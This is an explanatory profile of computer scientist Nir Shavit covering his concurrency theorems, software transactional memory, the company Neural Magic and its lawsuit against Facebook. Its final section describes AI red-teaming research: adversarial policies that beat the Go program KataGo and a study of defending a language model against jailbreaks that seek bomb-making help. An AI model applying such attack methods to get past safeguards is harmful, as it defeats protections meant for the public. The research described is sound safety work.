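# Nir Shavit: concurrency theory, Neural Magic and research on AI safety

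## Who is Nir Shavit, and what did he contribute to concurrent computing?

Nir Shavit is an Israeli computer scientist and a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He became known for his work in concurrent computing, the study of programs whose parts run at the same time and share data. He and Maurice Herlihy proved a theorem about which problems such programs can solve when any part may stall or stop without warning, and the two shared the 2004 Gödel Prize with Michael Saks and Fotios Zaharoglou. With Dan Touitou, he designed software transactional memory (STM), which lets a program change several memory locations all at once or not at all. He shared the 2012 Dijkstra Prize for that work. He later moved into brain mapping and machine learning, co-founded the company Neural Magic, and has co-authored papers on the safety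 of language models since 2024.

Shavit took his first two degrees at the Technion in Haifa, in 1984 and 1986, and his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1990, according to *Nir Shavit*, his page at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. He then held postdoctoral posts at IBM's Almaden laboratory, Stanford and MIT before joining the faculty of Tel Aviv University. By 2004 he was also working at Sun Microsystems, which made servers and the Java language. He joined MIT in 2011, he recalled in a short piece for the student newspaper, also titled *Nir Shavit*. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) made him a Fellow in 2013.

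### Two threads and one bank balance

A thread is a series of instructions that a processor works through in order. A program can have many threads, and on a machine with several processors they can run at the same time. In a shared-memory machine, threads communicate by reading and writing the same memory.

Suppose an account holds $100, and thread A is adding $50 while thread B is adding $20. Each thread has to read the balance, add its deposit and write the result back. If both read $100 before A writes $150 and B then writes $120, A's deposit is lost. Both threads followed their instructions correctly. The error came from the order of the steps, which depends on interrupts, memory delays and other things outside the programmer's control.

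The usual remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. A takes the lock, updates the balance and releases the lock, while B waits. The balance is now correct, but B's progress depends on A's. *Transactional Memory* (Herlihy and Moss, 1993) describes the problems this can cause. The operating system may suspend A while it holds the lock, so that every thread needing the account waits for one that isn't running ("convoying"). An urgent job may have to wait for a low-priority one that holds the lock ("priority inversion"). Transfers between accounts can also cause deadlock. If A locks savings and needs checking, while B locks checking and needs savings, both wait forever.

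Theorists therefore ask for a stronger guarantee. An algorithm is wait-free if every process (here, a thread) finishes in a bounded number of its own steps, even if others are slow or stop. An algorithm that relies on locks can't be wait-free, because a process that stops while holding a lock blocks every process that needs it. Some tasks have no wait-free algorithm that uses only reads and writes, and for years nobody had a general way to tell which tasks these were.

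### The asynchronous computability theorem

Researchers mostly proved earlier impossibility results by searching executions directly for a bad interleaving of steps. In 1988 Biran, Moran and Zaks found a cleaner method. They used graphs (points joined by lines) to characterize the tasks that a message-passing system can solve when one process fails, but the method was hard to extend to several failures. In *The Topological Structure of Asynchronous Computability* (1999), Herlihy and Shavit replaced the graphs with higher-dimensional shapes.

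In their picture, a point stands for one process together with its state, which can be its input, its output, or what it has read so far. A line joins two states that can occur together, a solid triangle joins three, and a solid tetrahedron joins four. Gluing these pieces together wherever they share a corner or a side gives a simplicial complex. Every task has an input complex of all permitted starting positions, an output complex of all permitted results, and a rule $\Delta$ that lists which results are acceptable for which inputs. A protocol (a program for the task) also has a complex, made of everything the processes might have read by the time they finish.

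The theorem states that a task has a wait-free protocol using reads and writes if and only if one can cut the input complex $\mathcal{I}$ into smaller pieces and map the result onto the output complex in a suitable way. The map $\mu$ must send each point to an output of the same process. It must send points that belong to one piece to outputs that belong to one piece. And for every small piece $S$ it must satisfy

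$$\mu(S) \in \Delta(\mathrm{carrier}(S, \mathcal{I})),$$

where the carrier is the smallest piece of the original input complex that contains $S$. In plain terms, the outputs have to be legal for the inputs of the processes that took part. Time, scheduling and failure have all dropped out of the statement.

Two processes are enough to see it work. P and Q each write their input into shared memory and then read the whole of it, once. Only three things can happen:

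| Order of events | P has read | Q has read |
|---|---|---|
| P reads before Q writes | only P's input | both inputs |
| Both write before either reads | both inputs | both inputs |
| Q reads before P writes | both inputs | only Q's input |

Each row is a line joining a state of P to a state of Q. The first two lines share Q's state, and the last two share P's, so the three lines form a path from "P has read only its own input" through the two "both inputs" states to "Q has read only its own input". Before the protocol ran, a single line joined P's input to Q's input, and the protocol divided it into these three.

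In the consensus task, all processes must give the same output, and that output must be some process's input. If P starts with 0 and Q with 1, the legal results are "both answer 0" and "both answer 1", which are two lines in the output complex with no point in common. At one end of the path, P has read only its own 0. P could be in this same state if Q had never started, so it must answer 0. Each state on the path can occur together with the next, so neighboring states must give the same answer, and every state on the path must answer 0. But at the far end Q has read only its own 1 and must answer 1. The outputs along the path would therefore have to move from one line to the other, which is impossible because the lines don't meet.

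More rounds of writing and reading don't help, because they cut the path into shorter pieces without breaking it. Herlihy and Shavit proved more generally that the complex of any wait-free read/write protocol has no holes in any dimension. Others had already proved consensus impossible by analyzing cases. The geometric proof relies only on the fact that a connected path can't be mapped continuously onto two disconnected pieces.

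A small change to the task illustrates the "if" half of the theorem. Herlihy and Shavit relaxed consensus so that, when the inputs differ, P may answer 1 while Q answers 0, but never the reverse. This adds a line joining the two pieces of the output complex, making it a path of three lines, and the three-line protocol path fits onto it exactly. In the resulting protocol, P answers 1 if it has read a 1 anywhere, and Q answers 0 if it has read a 0 anywhere.

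The approach became famous for a result about k-set agreement, a looser form of consensus proposed by Soma Chaudhuri that lets processes decide on up to k different values. She conjectured that no wait-free protocol exists when there are more than k processes. For example, three processes with inputs 0, 1 and 2 might be allowed at most two different answers. A solid triangle represents their starting position, and a protocol divides it into many small triangles. Each corner of the original triangle must keep its own value, because a process running alone has no access to the others' inputs, and points along a side may use only the values at that side's two ends. Sperner's lemma, a standard result in topology, then guarantees a small triangle whose corners have all three values. This triangle represents a possible execution in which the processes give three different answers.

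The theorem also bears on renaming, which Herlihy and Shavit (2004), in *Topology and Distributed Computing*, illustrated with aircraft that choose their own altitudes and may only compare flight numbers. Three planes can't always manage with four altitudes; they need five. (The general form of this bound later needed correction. In 2008 Armando Castañeda and Sergio Rajsbaum showed that it fails for some numbers of processes, of which six is the smallest.)

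Herlihy and Shavit, Saks and Zaharoglou, and Elizabeth Borowsky and Eli Gafni independently reached the set-agreement result in 1993, but only the first two teams won the Gödel Prize for it. The blog Computational Complexity (2004) noted that Borowsky and Gafni had published at the same conference and that the prize goes only to journal articles. Saks and Zaharoglou treated what the processes collectively know as a topological space and used a relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a technique that Herlihy and Shavit thought was specific to set agreement. Herlihy and Shavit's theorem covers every task of its kind. The citation in ACM SIGACT's *2004 Gödel Prize* (2004) honors both papers for turning a dynamic problem into a static one and ranks the result among the most important breakthroughs in the theory of distributed computing.

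The theorem applies only to tasks that each process performs once, in memory that supports just reads and writes. The 2004 lecture listed long-running computations, randomization and stronger memory operations as open problems. Attiya, Castañeda and Nowak extended the theorem beyond its original model in *Topological Characterization of Task Solvability in General Models of Computation* (2023).

The consensus result matters for processor design. Herlihy had shown earlier that any operation able to solve consensus is universal, as the IEEE Computer Society notes in its profile of him. Programmers can use such an operation to build wait-free versions of all other shared objects. Reads and writes cannot solve consensus, so the hardware has to supply a stronger operation. One example is the pair load-linked/store-conditional, in which a thread reads a location and its later write succeeds only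 if no thread has written there in between.

### Software transactional memory

Load-linked/store-conditional protects a single memory location, but a bank transfer involves two, and an update to a linked list may involve several. To handle such cases, Herlihy and Moss proposed in 1993 that chips support transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that either take effect as one step or have no effect. Each processor would get a small extra cache to hold a transaction's tentative writes, and the circuitry that already keeps the processors' caches consistent would detect conflicts between transactions. A transaction that finished without a conflict would make all its writes visible at once, while one that met a conflict would discard them and try again.

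No such chip was on sale. Shavit and Touitou (1995), in *Software Transactional Memory*, kept the transaction and did without the new hardware, using only load-linked/store-conditional. Their design, which Shavit and Touitou (1997), in *Software transactional memory*, set out in full, handles a transfer between memory cells 3 and 8 like this:

1. The thread declares its transaction. It writes a record into shared memory that lists the cells it will touch, in increasing order.
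2. It takes ownership. Alongside the memory there is a second table with one entry per cell, which names the transaction that currently owns it. The thread claims cell 3 first, then cell 8.
3. If it gets both, it marks the transaction as successful, saves the old values, computes and writes the new ones, and releases the cells. This is the commit.
4. If another transaction already owns cell 8, the thread marks its own attempt as failed, releases cell 3, helps the owner of cell 8 to finish, and starts again.

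Threads can help each other because the record is in shared memory, where any thread can read it and carry out the remaining steps. A thread that stalls halfway through a transfer therefore doesn't block the account. A helper that resumes late could make the transfer twice, so each record has a version number, which the helper checks before it writes. If the number has changed, the transaction is over and the helper stops.

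Claiming cells in increasing order prevents the savings-and-checking deadlock and also ensures that some transaction always eventually succeeds. If transactions failed forever and none succeeded, some cells would be the site of infinitely many failures, and one of those cells would have the highest address. Each failure there would mean that another transaction already owned the cell. That transaction must also have failed, and because it claims cells in order, it must have failed at a higher address. Some higher cell would then also have infinitely many failures, which is a contradiction. Shavit and Touitou call this property non-blocking. It is weaker than wait-freedom, since one thread may keep retrying while others succeed.

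Earlier non-blocking methods also used helping, but recursively. A thread that held cell 3 and found cell 8 taken would keep cell 3 while it helped the owner of cell 8, so every thread waiting for cell 3 had to help both of them, and so on down the chain. Much of that work was wasted, because the first thread's operation was likely to fail anyway once cell 8 had changed. In Shavit and Touitou's design, the thread releases cell 3 before helping. They compared the two approaches on simulated machines with up to 60 processors in use. When every processor kept incrementing one shared counter, STM ran from about twice to more than eight times as fast as the best-developed recursive method.

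Shavit and Touitou reported in their introduction, however, that a good queue lock was generally faster than STM, except where threads mostly touched different cells. STM's advantages were portability and resilience to stalled threads. A thread also had to know in advance all the cells it would use. This ruled out, for example, walking down a list to find the right place to insert an item, which Herlihy and Moss's hardware allowed as long as the transaction fitted in the cache. In 2003, *Software Transactional Memory for Dynamic-sized Data Structures* presented the first STM without that limit.

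The 2012 Dijkstra Prize, which honors distributed computing papers whose influence has been evident for at least ten years, went to both papers on transactional memory. Keidar (2012), in *Distributed Computing Column 48*, explained that Herlihy and Moss introduced the idea and a way to support it in hardware, and that Shavit and Touitou showed how to implement it without such hardware. By then the 1993 paper had nearly 1,400 citations and the 1995 paper almost 1,000, according to the press release quoted by the Computing Community Consortium (2012). Most of those citations had come late. In their acceptance speech, Herlihy and Shavit said that the idea had been slow to catch on, and compared their community to a dog that spends its days chasing cars and suddenly catches one.

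### Was it a research toy?

Four years before the prize, Cascaval and colleagues (2008), who had spent two years building an STM system at IBM, reported discouraging results in *Software Transactional Memory: Why Is It Only a Research Toy?* On a machine with four cores and eight hardware threads, they compared three leading systems, from IBM, Intel and Sun, with plain code running on one thread. IBM's system needed four threads to match the plain code's speed on a clustering benchmark, and none of the three matched it on a simulated travel-booking system, even with eight threads. The systems were slow because their bookkeeping added tens of instructions to every read or write of shared data inside a transaction. The group also doubted that transactions were as simple to use as advertised, since programmers still had to worry about code outside the transaction touching the same data, and about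 actions that no system can undo. They had found no large application that used STM.

Dragojević and colleagues (2011), in *Why STM Can Be More Than A Research Toy*, reran the comparison with a newer system on 17 workloads. STM with 64 hardware threads was on average about 9 times as fast as single-threaded code, and up to 29 times as fast. On a 16-core machine, it was up to 9 times as fast. Four threads were enough for STM to outperform single-threaded code on 14 of the 17 workloads on the larger machine and 13 on the smaller. They attributed the disagreement to the IBM group having set up its benchmarks so that threads collided more often, used a machine with fewer real cores, and tested less efficient software.

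The reply refutes the claim that STM can't beat sequential code. But The Paper Trail's *STM* (2011), a blog post written in response, objected that beating one thread with many is the least anyone should expect of a parallel method, and Dragojević and colleagues had not compared STM with careful locking in their study. Their best figures also came from code in which programmers had marked every shared access by hand. When a compiler did that work and the system handled the awkward cases automatically, STM still beat sequential code on 10 of 14 workloads, but on only 5 with four threads. The case for transactions is that they spare programmers effort, so the automatic version is the one that matters, and the evidence for it was mixed.

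For a while, hardware support seemed to be the solution. Intel and IBM both announced chips with transactional memory around the time of the prize, and Cain, Frey and colleagues called it a commercial reality in *Robust Architectural Support for Transactional Memory in the Power Architecture* (2013). Two of them, Harold Cain and Maged Michael, had co-written the "research toy" article. But Intel later switched the feature off by default on several generations of processors after researchers found that attackers could exploit it (Fudzilla, *Intel disables TSX by default*, 2021). Arm withdrew its version, which had "not been adopted by the ecosystem", according to *Remove FEAT_TME assembly and ACLE support*, a change to the widely used compiler LLVM. In November 2025 the maintainers of the GNU C library, a basic component of most Linux systems, agreed to drop code that used hardware transactions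 to speed up locks. Wilco Dijkstra, an Arm engineer who approved the change, wrote in *Remove support for lock elision* (2025) that transactional memory "looks dead".

He was talking about hardware. The software form needs no special chip, and it survives in some programming languages. In their speech, Herlihy and Shavit named Clojure, Scala, Haskell, Java and Python, some with transactions built in and others through libraries. Haskell and Clojure still ship with them. Software transactions have a respectable niche, but fall well short of the mainstream use the two expected in 2012.

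### The textbook

*The Art of Multiprocessor Programming*, which Herlihy and Shavit published in 2008, covers both sides of this work. The first part, on principles, explains mutual exclusion, what correctness means when operations overlap, and the ranking of hardware instructions by how many processes they can bring to consensus. The second part, on practice, works through locks, queues, stacks, hash tables and other concurrent data structures (ways of storing data that many threads can read and change at the same time without corrupting it). It includes programs in Java and ends with a chapter on transactional memory.

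The chapter on linked lists shows the method best. It builds the same list five times. The first version has one lock for the whole list and the second has a lock on every item. The third searches without locks, then locks the spot it has found and checks that nothing has changed. The fourth marks an item as deleted before unlinking it, which makes most of the checking unnecessary. The fifth has no locks and relies on compare-and-set, an instruction that changes a location only if it still holds an expected value. This last version can't rely on reads and writes alone, because a list that reports whether an item was already present would let two threads reach consensus, which the first part of the book shows reads and writes can't do.

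The book is also read outside universities. MIT CSAIL says it is on Intel's recommended reading list and has slides, code and homework for teachers. Its long treatment of locks suits readers outside universities. At the 2012 conference where Shavit received the Dijkstra Prize, Dave Dice of Oracle Labs described the heavily threaded Java software he worked with. According to a review in Keidar's column, that software used locks everywhere, rarely used lock-free structures, and had no wait-free code.

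## How did he move from concurrency to machine learning, and what did Neural Magic do?

In 2016, after about three decades of work on multiprocessors, Shavit began working on how to map which neurons connect to which in a piece of brain. Researchers in this field, connectomics, cut tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice under an electron microscope and follow every nerve fiber from image to image. Even a speck of tissue yields more images than people can trace by hand, so Shavit's group at MIT began using neural networks.

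A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as turning any negative value into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its answers are, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, specific set of data. Inference means running the finished network on new inputs, with the weights fixed. Most of the work in inference is multiplying by weights. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the sum, so a program can skip weights or activations that are zero. The share that are zero is called the network's sparsity.

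Most researchers ran their neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose thousands of small cores carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. Shavit didn't know how to program GPUs. He used central processing units (CPUs) instead, the general-purpose chips in laptops and servers, and found that they could do the same job "if programmed in the right way". He described this in *The startup making deep learning possible without specialized hardware*, an MIT Technology Review article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

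Alex Matveev, a research scientist at MIT, worked with Shavit on the brain data. The two founded Neural Magic in Somerville, Massachusetts, to sell the result. The company's *Company Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the founding year as 2018, but its *Complaint* (2020), from a lawsuit against Facebook, gives 2017 in one paragraph and 2018 in another. Shavit was chief executive in those years, and the company's slogan was "No-Hardware AI".

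### Skipping the zeros

Shavit explained the technical idea behind Neural Magic in *Tissue vs. Silicon*, a talk on the program of EPFL's *PODC 2022 Workshop* in Salerno on July 25, 2022. Software normally runs a neural network one layer at a time, writing each layer's activations to main memory and reading them back to start the next. This works on a GPU because its memory is very fast. A CPU's main memory is too slow for this, but a CPU has large caches, which are smaller, faster memories next to the cores.

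Neural Magic pruned the network, setting most of its weights to zero and skipping them, and changed the order of the computation. Its software takes one piece of the input through several layers before starting on the next, so the activations in between stay in the cache. Pruning alone would have helped much less, because a CPU with less arithmetic to do would mostly wait for memory. The new order also meant that a core no longer had to wait for all the others at the end of each layer, a kind of problem familiar to Shavit from concurrency.

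A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so one pass needs a million multiplications. At 4 bytes each, the weights fill 4 megabytes. Setting 90% of them to zero leaves 100,000 multiplications, so the layer would run ten times as fast if its speed depended only on the number of multiplications.

But the program now has to record where each surviving weight belongs. With 2 bytes per position, the layer takes up 600 kilobytes, which is about a seventh of the original and not a tenth. (It does now fit in a 1-megabyte cache, as the full layer didn't.) CPUs also gain much of their speed by multiplying 16 or so neighboring numbers with one instruction, and scattered survivors are harder to pack into such groups. Suppose these costs reduce the gain on the multiplications from tenfold to sixfold. Suppose also that multiplications took 80% of the original running time, and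 that pruning leaves the other 20% untouched. The new running time, as a fraction of the old, is

$$0.20 + \frac{0.80}{6} \approx 0.33,$$

so the network runs three times as fast. Even a perfect tenfold gain on the multiplications would make it only 3.6 times as fast. These numbers are made up for illustration, but any pruned network faces the same limits.

The company itself claimed much larger gains. Shavit's slides present a CPU as equal to a GPU when it runs a 95% sparse model on DeepSparse, Neural Magic's inference software. Mark Kurtz promised "GPU speeds on commodity CPUs" in *Software-Delivered AI*, a company demonstration at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Brian Stevens, a later chief executive, told Pulse 2.0 in *Neural Magic* that results on the industry benchmark MLPerf showed a 175-fold gain in CPU performance in 2022 and a gain of about 1,000-fold six months later.

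Stevens named neither the models nor the baseline in that remark, and sparsity alone can't explain a 1,000-fold figure. Skipping 95% of the weights saves at most a factor of 20. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 might give another factor of 4, bringing the total to 80. The remaining factor of 12 or so must come from something else, such as a smaller model, better code or a slow baseline. The figure is therefore poor evidence for the bet on sparsity, even if the benchmark runs were sound.

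### Predicting a network's error

A faster, pruned network is useful only if it still gives good answers. While building Neural Magic, Shavit co-wrote two papers on predicting a network's error without training every candidate. Jonathan Rosenfeld of MIT is the first author of both, and Shavit is the last.

In the earlier one, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, asked how error on new examples depends on the number of weights $m$ and the number of training examples $n$. They trained the same designs at many sizes, on six image datasets and three text datasets, and found that one simple formula described most of what they saw:

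$$\tilde{\epsilon}(m,n) = a\,n^{-\alpha} + b\,m^{-\beta} + c_\infty.$$

The first term is the error due to limited data, the second is the error due to a limited model, and the third is a floor that neither can remove. If $\beta$ were 0.5, for instance, four times as many weights would halve the second term and leave the others alone. This explains why enlarging a model eventually stops helping unless the data grow too. Very small networks do no better than random guessing, at an error $\epsilon_0$, so the full formula adds a smooth transition from that level:

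$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_0\,\frac{\tilde{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\tilde{\epsilon}^2 + \eta^2}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the point at which learning takes hold. They chose this transition for convenience and had no theory behind it.

With at most six adjustable numbers per dataset, the formula matched 42 to 49 measurements with a mean deviation under 1% and a standard deviation under 5%. To test extrapolation, which is harder, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to image models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of weights, trained on at most an eighth of the ImageNet photographs, and then predicted the error for larger models and datasets. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% on ImageNet and 0.5% on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

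The formula also shows how to reach a chosen error with the least training computation. That computation grows with $m \times n$ and is lowest where $\alpha a n^{-\alpha} = \beta b m^{-\beta}$, so model and data should grow together in a fixed relation. Others had already found power laws for data alone, and the new step was to cover both data and model size in a single formula. DeepMind's influential "Chinchilla" study of language models used the same three terms in 2022. But the 2019 evidence came from much smaller networks. The largest standard language model in it had 41 million weights, and the group kept training settings such as the learning rate fixed at every size.

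The second paper, *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues, 2020), applied the approach to pruning. It studied a standard method that trains a network, removes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their values from early in training, and trains again. Each round keeps 80% of the weights that were left, so removing 90% takes about ten rounds.

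As the density $d$ (the fraction of weights left) falls, the error at first barely moves. It then climbs along a power law, and finally levels off at a high value. The fitted curve is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{full}}\left(\frac{d^2 + r^2 p^2}{d^2 + p^2}\right)^{\gamma/2}, \quad \text{with } r^{\gamma} = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{high}}}{\epsilon_{\text{full}}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{full}}$ is the error before pruning, $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ is the error at the high plateau, $\gamma$ is the steepness of the climb, and $p$ sets where the climb ends and the high plateau begins. Networks of different depth $l$ and width $w$ followed the same curve when $l^{\phi}w^{\psi}d$ replaced $d$, with $\phi$ and $\psi$ fitted to the data. A wide network with few weights left can therefore have the same error as a narrow one with many.

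A fit with five parameters covered 4,301 pruned networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a separate fit covered 274 on ImageNet. The mean deviation was below 2% and the standard deviation below 6%. Much of this deviation may be noise, because repeating the same CIFAR-10 experiment with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 3.4%.

Engineers usually prune a network until just before its error rises. According to the formula, they can get a smaller network with the same target error by starting with a somewhat larger one and pruning past that point, until the error rises to the target. Starting with a network that is much too large leaves more weights than necessary. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the predicted minimum size was within 25% of the real one.

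This was useful to a company that sold pruning, but it didn't show how much faster a pruned network would run. The formula uses the number of weights, and the layer example shows that running time doesn't fall in proportion to that number. Earlier work cited in the paper had cut networks to between a half and a fifth of their original size with no rise in error, whereas a 95% sparse model is a twentieth of its original size.

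### The suit against Facebook

Neural Magic's first employee was Aleksandar Zlateski, a computer scientist with a doctorate from MIT, who joined as technology director in March 2018 and left for Facebook in July 2019. That November, Facebook published code for multiplying sparse matrices quickly on CPUs and thanked Zlateski in the release notes for his contributions. Neural Magic sued Zlateski and Facebook in March 2020. It alleged that Facebook's code contained Neural Magic's secret algorithms, and claimed that its side-by-side tests of the two companies' programs proved this.

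Facebook declined to comment at the time, Vanian (2020) reported in *A.I. startup accuses Facebook of stealing its software*. It later argued in court that Neural Magic had not identified any protectable secret and that Zlateski had not acquired the information improperly, according to Brittain (2023) in *Meta must face trial over AI trade secrets, judge says*. The two sides also disagreed about what Zlateski already knew, since he had worked on speeding up neural networks on CPUs before Neural Magic existed. The defendants said that research covered sparse networks, while Neural Magic insisted that it covered only dense ones.

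Judge Denise Casper refused a preliminary injunction in May 2020. She found it uncertain whether the algorithms were trade secrets and whether the defendants had obtained them by improper means, Mealey's reported in *Questions Prevent Tech Company's Bid For Injunction In Trade Secrets Dispute* (2020). Her main ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Neural Magic, Inc. v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023), mostly favored Neural Magic. She allowed 40 of the 41 alleged secrets to go to a jury, though she dismissed the claims about Zlateski's non-compete clause and unfair business practices. She ruled that one expert could testify that Meta, formerly Facebook, owed up to $766 million in royalties, but excluded another's opinion that Neural Magic had lost more than $880 million in value.

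According to Law360's *Neural Magic, Inc. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. and Aleksander Zlateski*, the companies told the court on August 8, 2023, a month before the scheduled trial, that they had settled. They kept the terms private and asked for a dismissal that bars Neural Magic from suing again, according to Digital Watch's *Meta settles lawsuit with AI startup Neural Magic over trade secrets allegations*. So no court decided whether Facebook had taken anything.

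### Language models and the sale to Red Hat

In April 2023, insideBIGDATA's *Power to the Data Report* (2023) still described Neural Magic as a company that ran networks on CPUs and had raised $50 million. But ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and large language models fit the original design poorly. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, far more than any CPU cache holds. The processor has to go through those weights again for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. For a single user, it spends much of its time waiting for memory.

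One remedy is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 3.5 gigabytes. Dan Alistarh, a former postdoc of Shavit's, led machine learning research at Neural Magic while a professor at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA). Alistarh, Elias Frantar and colleagues, not Shavit, developed GPTQ, a quantization method, and SparseGPT, which prunes language models. ISTA (2025) says both methods came out of its collaboration with the company.

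Alistarh explained GPTQ to Shavit in *Finding the next breakthrough*, an undated interview for Red Hat's research magazine that must be from mid-2025 or later because it mentions the Kimi K2 model. GPTQ compresses a trained model one layer at a time. Given a layer's weight matrix $W$ and a sample of its inputs $X$, it looks for a compressed matrix $\hat{W}$ that gives nearly the same outputs, keeping $\|WX - \hat{W}X\|^2$ small. This avoids the repeated retraining used in the 2020 pruning paper, which would be prohibitively expensive for a model with billions of weights. Alistarh once counted 55 million downloads of GPTQ models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

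Neural Magic had promised AI without special hardware, but it later worked on making that hardware more productive too. It became a leading contributor to vLLM, an open-source program from UC Berkeley that serves language models to many users at once, usually in data centers. With many users, arithmetic becomes a bottleneck again, and Alistarh said that compressing the weights alone no longer helps enough. The activations and the model's stored record of the conversation have to shrink too. The most efficient format that Nvidia and AMD GPUs both support is 4 bits, and he said using it well from end to end was the biggest problem his team was working on.

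That is a retreat from the CPU bet, at least for large language models. It doesn't refute the claim about image networks, which can be small enough after pruning for the cache to matter. The idea that trained networks contain a lot of redundancy also held up, but quantization did more to exploit it than sparsity did. Alistarh told Shavit that successful models had mostly adopted quantization. He thought sparsity might come back, because a 2-bit format has only four values and one of them is zero, so many weights will be zero.

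Red Hat, the open-source software company owned by IBM, completed its purchase of Neural Magic on January 13, 2025. In its announcement, Red Hat emphasized vLLM and Neural Magic's skill in optimizing language models, and said it planned to build both into its AI products. Shavit kept his MIT post and is also on Red Hat's technical staff, according to his author page in Red Hat Research Quarterly.

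### Brains, chips and programmers

Shavit's case for CPUs drew on a broader argument about brains. In the Salerno talk he estimated how much computing the human cortex does, and warned his audience to take the figures with a grain of salt. He assumed 16 billion neurons, each firing 0.16 times a second and connected to about 700 others:

$$16 \times 10^9 \times 0.16 \times 700 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{12}$$

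operations a second. An iPhone manages about 5 trillion. A pod of Google's TPU chips, at 100,000 trillion, does some 55,000 times as much as the cortex. (His slides put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude, which fits his lower guess of 70 connections per neuron.) Memory was the reverse. Storing 300 trillion synapses, the contacts between neurons, at 4 bytes each would take 1.2 petabytes, while a GPU of the time had 16 to 32 gigabytes. Shavit concluded that the industry was building machines with enormous computing power and little memory, when a brain-like machine would need a phone's computing power and a petabyte of memory.

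The estimate counts each signal across each connection as one operation, so the brain's total would be higher if a synapse does more than that. Shavit conceded that nobody yet knows the wiring that would let a machine work with so little arithmetic. He ended by asking whether future networks would need special chips or only some extra instructions in ordinary CPUs.

Shavit was still asking about sparsity in the Red Hat interview. When Alistarh guessed that 90% of a language model's weights are "probably useless", Shavit replied that this was potentially a tenfold speed-up, an ideal figure that ignores overheads. Shavit suggested that the features a network represents might be much sparser than its weights. Alistarh agreed, and expected the next breakthrough in compression to come from that sparsity. Shavit found it "kind of scary" that models might need to shrink a thousandfold or more with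 no tools to do it, when the brain has a quadrillion parameters.

Shavit asked whether language models would write code and invent algorithms, and offered no forecast of his own. Alistarh thought that programmers who write very fast, hardware-specific code would be fine for "at least a little while longer". He said the models he had used explored widely but not deeply, and had never surprised him with an idea that his students couldn't have reached. Shavit pressed him on whether writing hardware-specific code was really harder than the mathematics problems that machines were already solving.

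## What did the jailbreak-defense paper find, and what was his part in it?

Shavit came to AI safety alongside one of his doctoral students, Tony T. Wang, who studies how well AI systems withstand deliberate attempts to make them fail. Their first papers together were on other subjects. *Cliff-Learning* (Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues, 2023) returned to how a network's error falls as its training set grows. Rosenfeld, first author on the 2019 formula, was again a co-author. The paper found that when a model already trained on a large general dataset has seen only a few examples of a new task, it often improves faster than that formula's power law. One such model reached human accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with about a thousandth of the data that training from scratch would take.

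They attribute this to earlier training, which gave the model assumptions that suit the task. Their simplest illustration is a linear rule with $d$ unknown numbers. A method that assumes the rule is linear can recover it perfectly from $d$ exact examples, but not from fewer. The error of a method that just copies the nearest example falls only as $n^{-2/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so with $d = 5$ it needs nearly six times as much data to halve its error. The effect wasn't universal, as the same kind of model stayed much closer to a power law on pictures of house numbers. Wang and Shavit also co-wrote *Forbidden Facts*, a December 2023 study of Meta's language model Llama-2, which is listed in DBLP under *Tony T. Wang 0001*.

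Wang was better known for work on the board game Go, in which Shavit had no part. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength by luring it into a blunder that a human would easily avoid, though amateurs could beat the program itself. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, with Wang as one of three advisers, then tried three ways of fixing the weakness. Extra training on examples of the attack cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but retraining the attacker raised it back to 92% and took only 8% of the computation spent on the defense. Repeated rounds of attack and defense also failed, as did a different network design.

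Wang's present position is unclear. FAR.AI, a safety research organization that worked on the Go papers, has an undated profile, *Tony Wang*, that describes him as an MIT doctoral student advised by Shavit. It also shows "NIST", the US standards institute, without explanation. He still gave MIT as his affiliation in October 2025 in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues), a paper on getting models to describe their own fine-tuning.

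### One forbidden kind of help

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. In 2024, nobody could yet reliably stop a model from breaking a long list of rules without also making it much less useful. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether anyone could solve what looked like an easier problem: stopping a model from helping with just one thing, making a bomb, while leaving its other abilities intact. Developers were already trying to prevent this, and a simple word filter wouldn't be enough.

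They also defined failure narrowly. A reply counted only if it gave accurate, specific technical information well beyond an encyclopedia's basic description and added something that wasn't already in the request. The request and reply together also had to be enough for a middle-school student to build a lethal device. Vague, wrong or invented instructions didn't count, so a defense could let through a good deal of unpleasant text and still pass.

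People judged the replies, because an automated judge would have made the test circular. Suppose a grading program misses 10 of every 100 harmful replies. If a developer also uses that program as the filter, it blocks 90 and lets 10 through. The program then grades those 10 as harmless, so the defense gets a perfect score.

Human judgment is expensive and hard for others to reproduce, and here the judges were the paper's authors, who had designed one of the defenses. Two or more had to agree on borderline cases. They couldn't read every reply, so they sampled those most likely to be harmful, which makes some of the attack success rates they report minimums.

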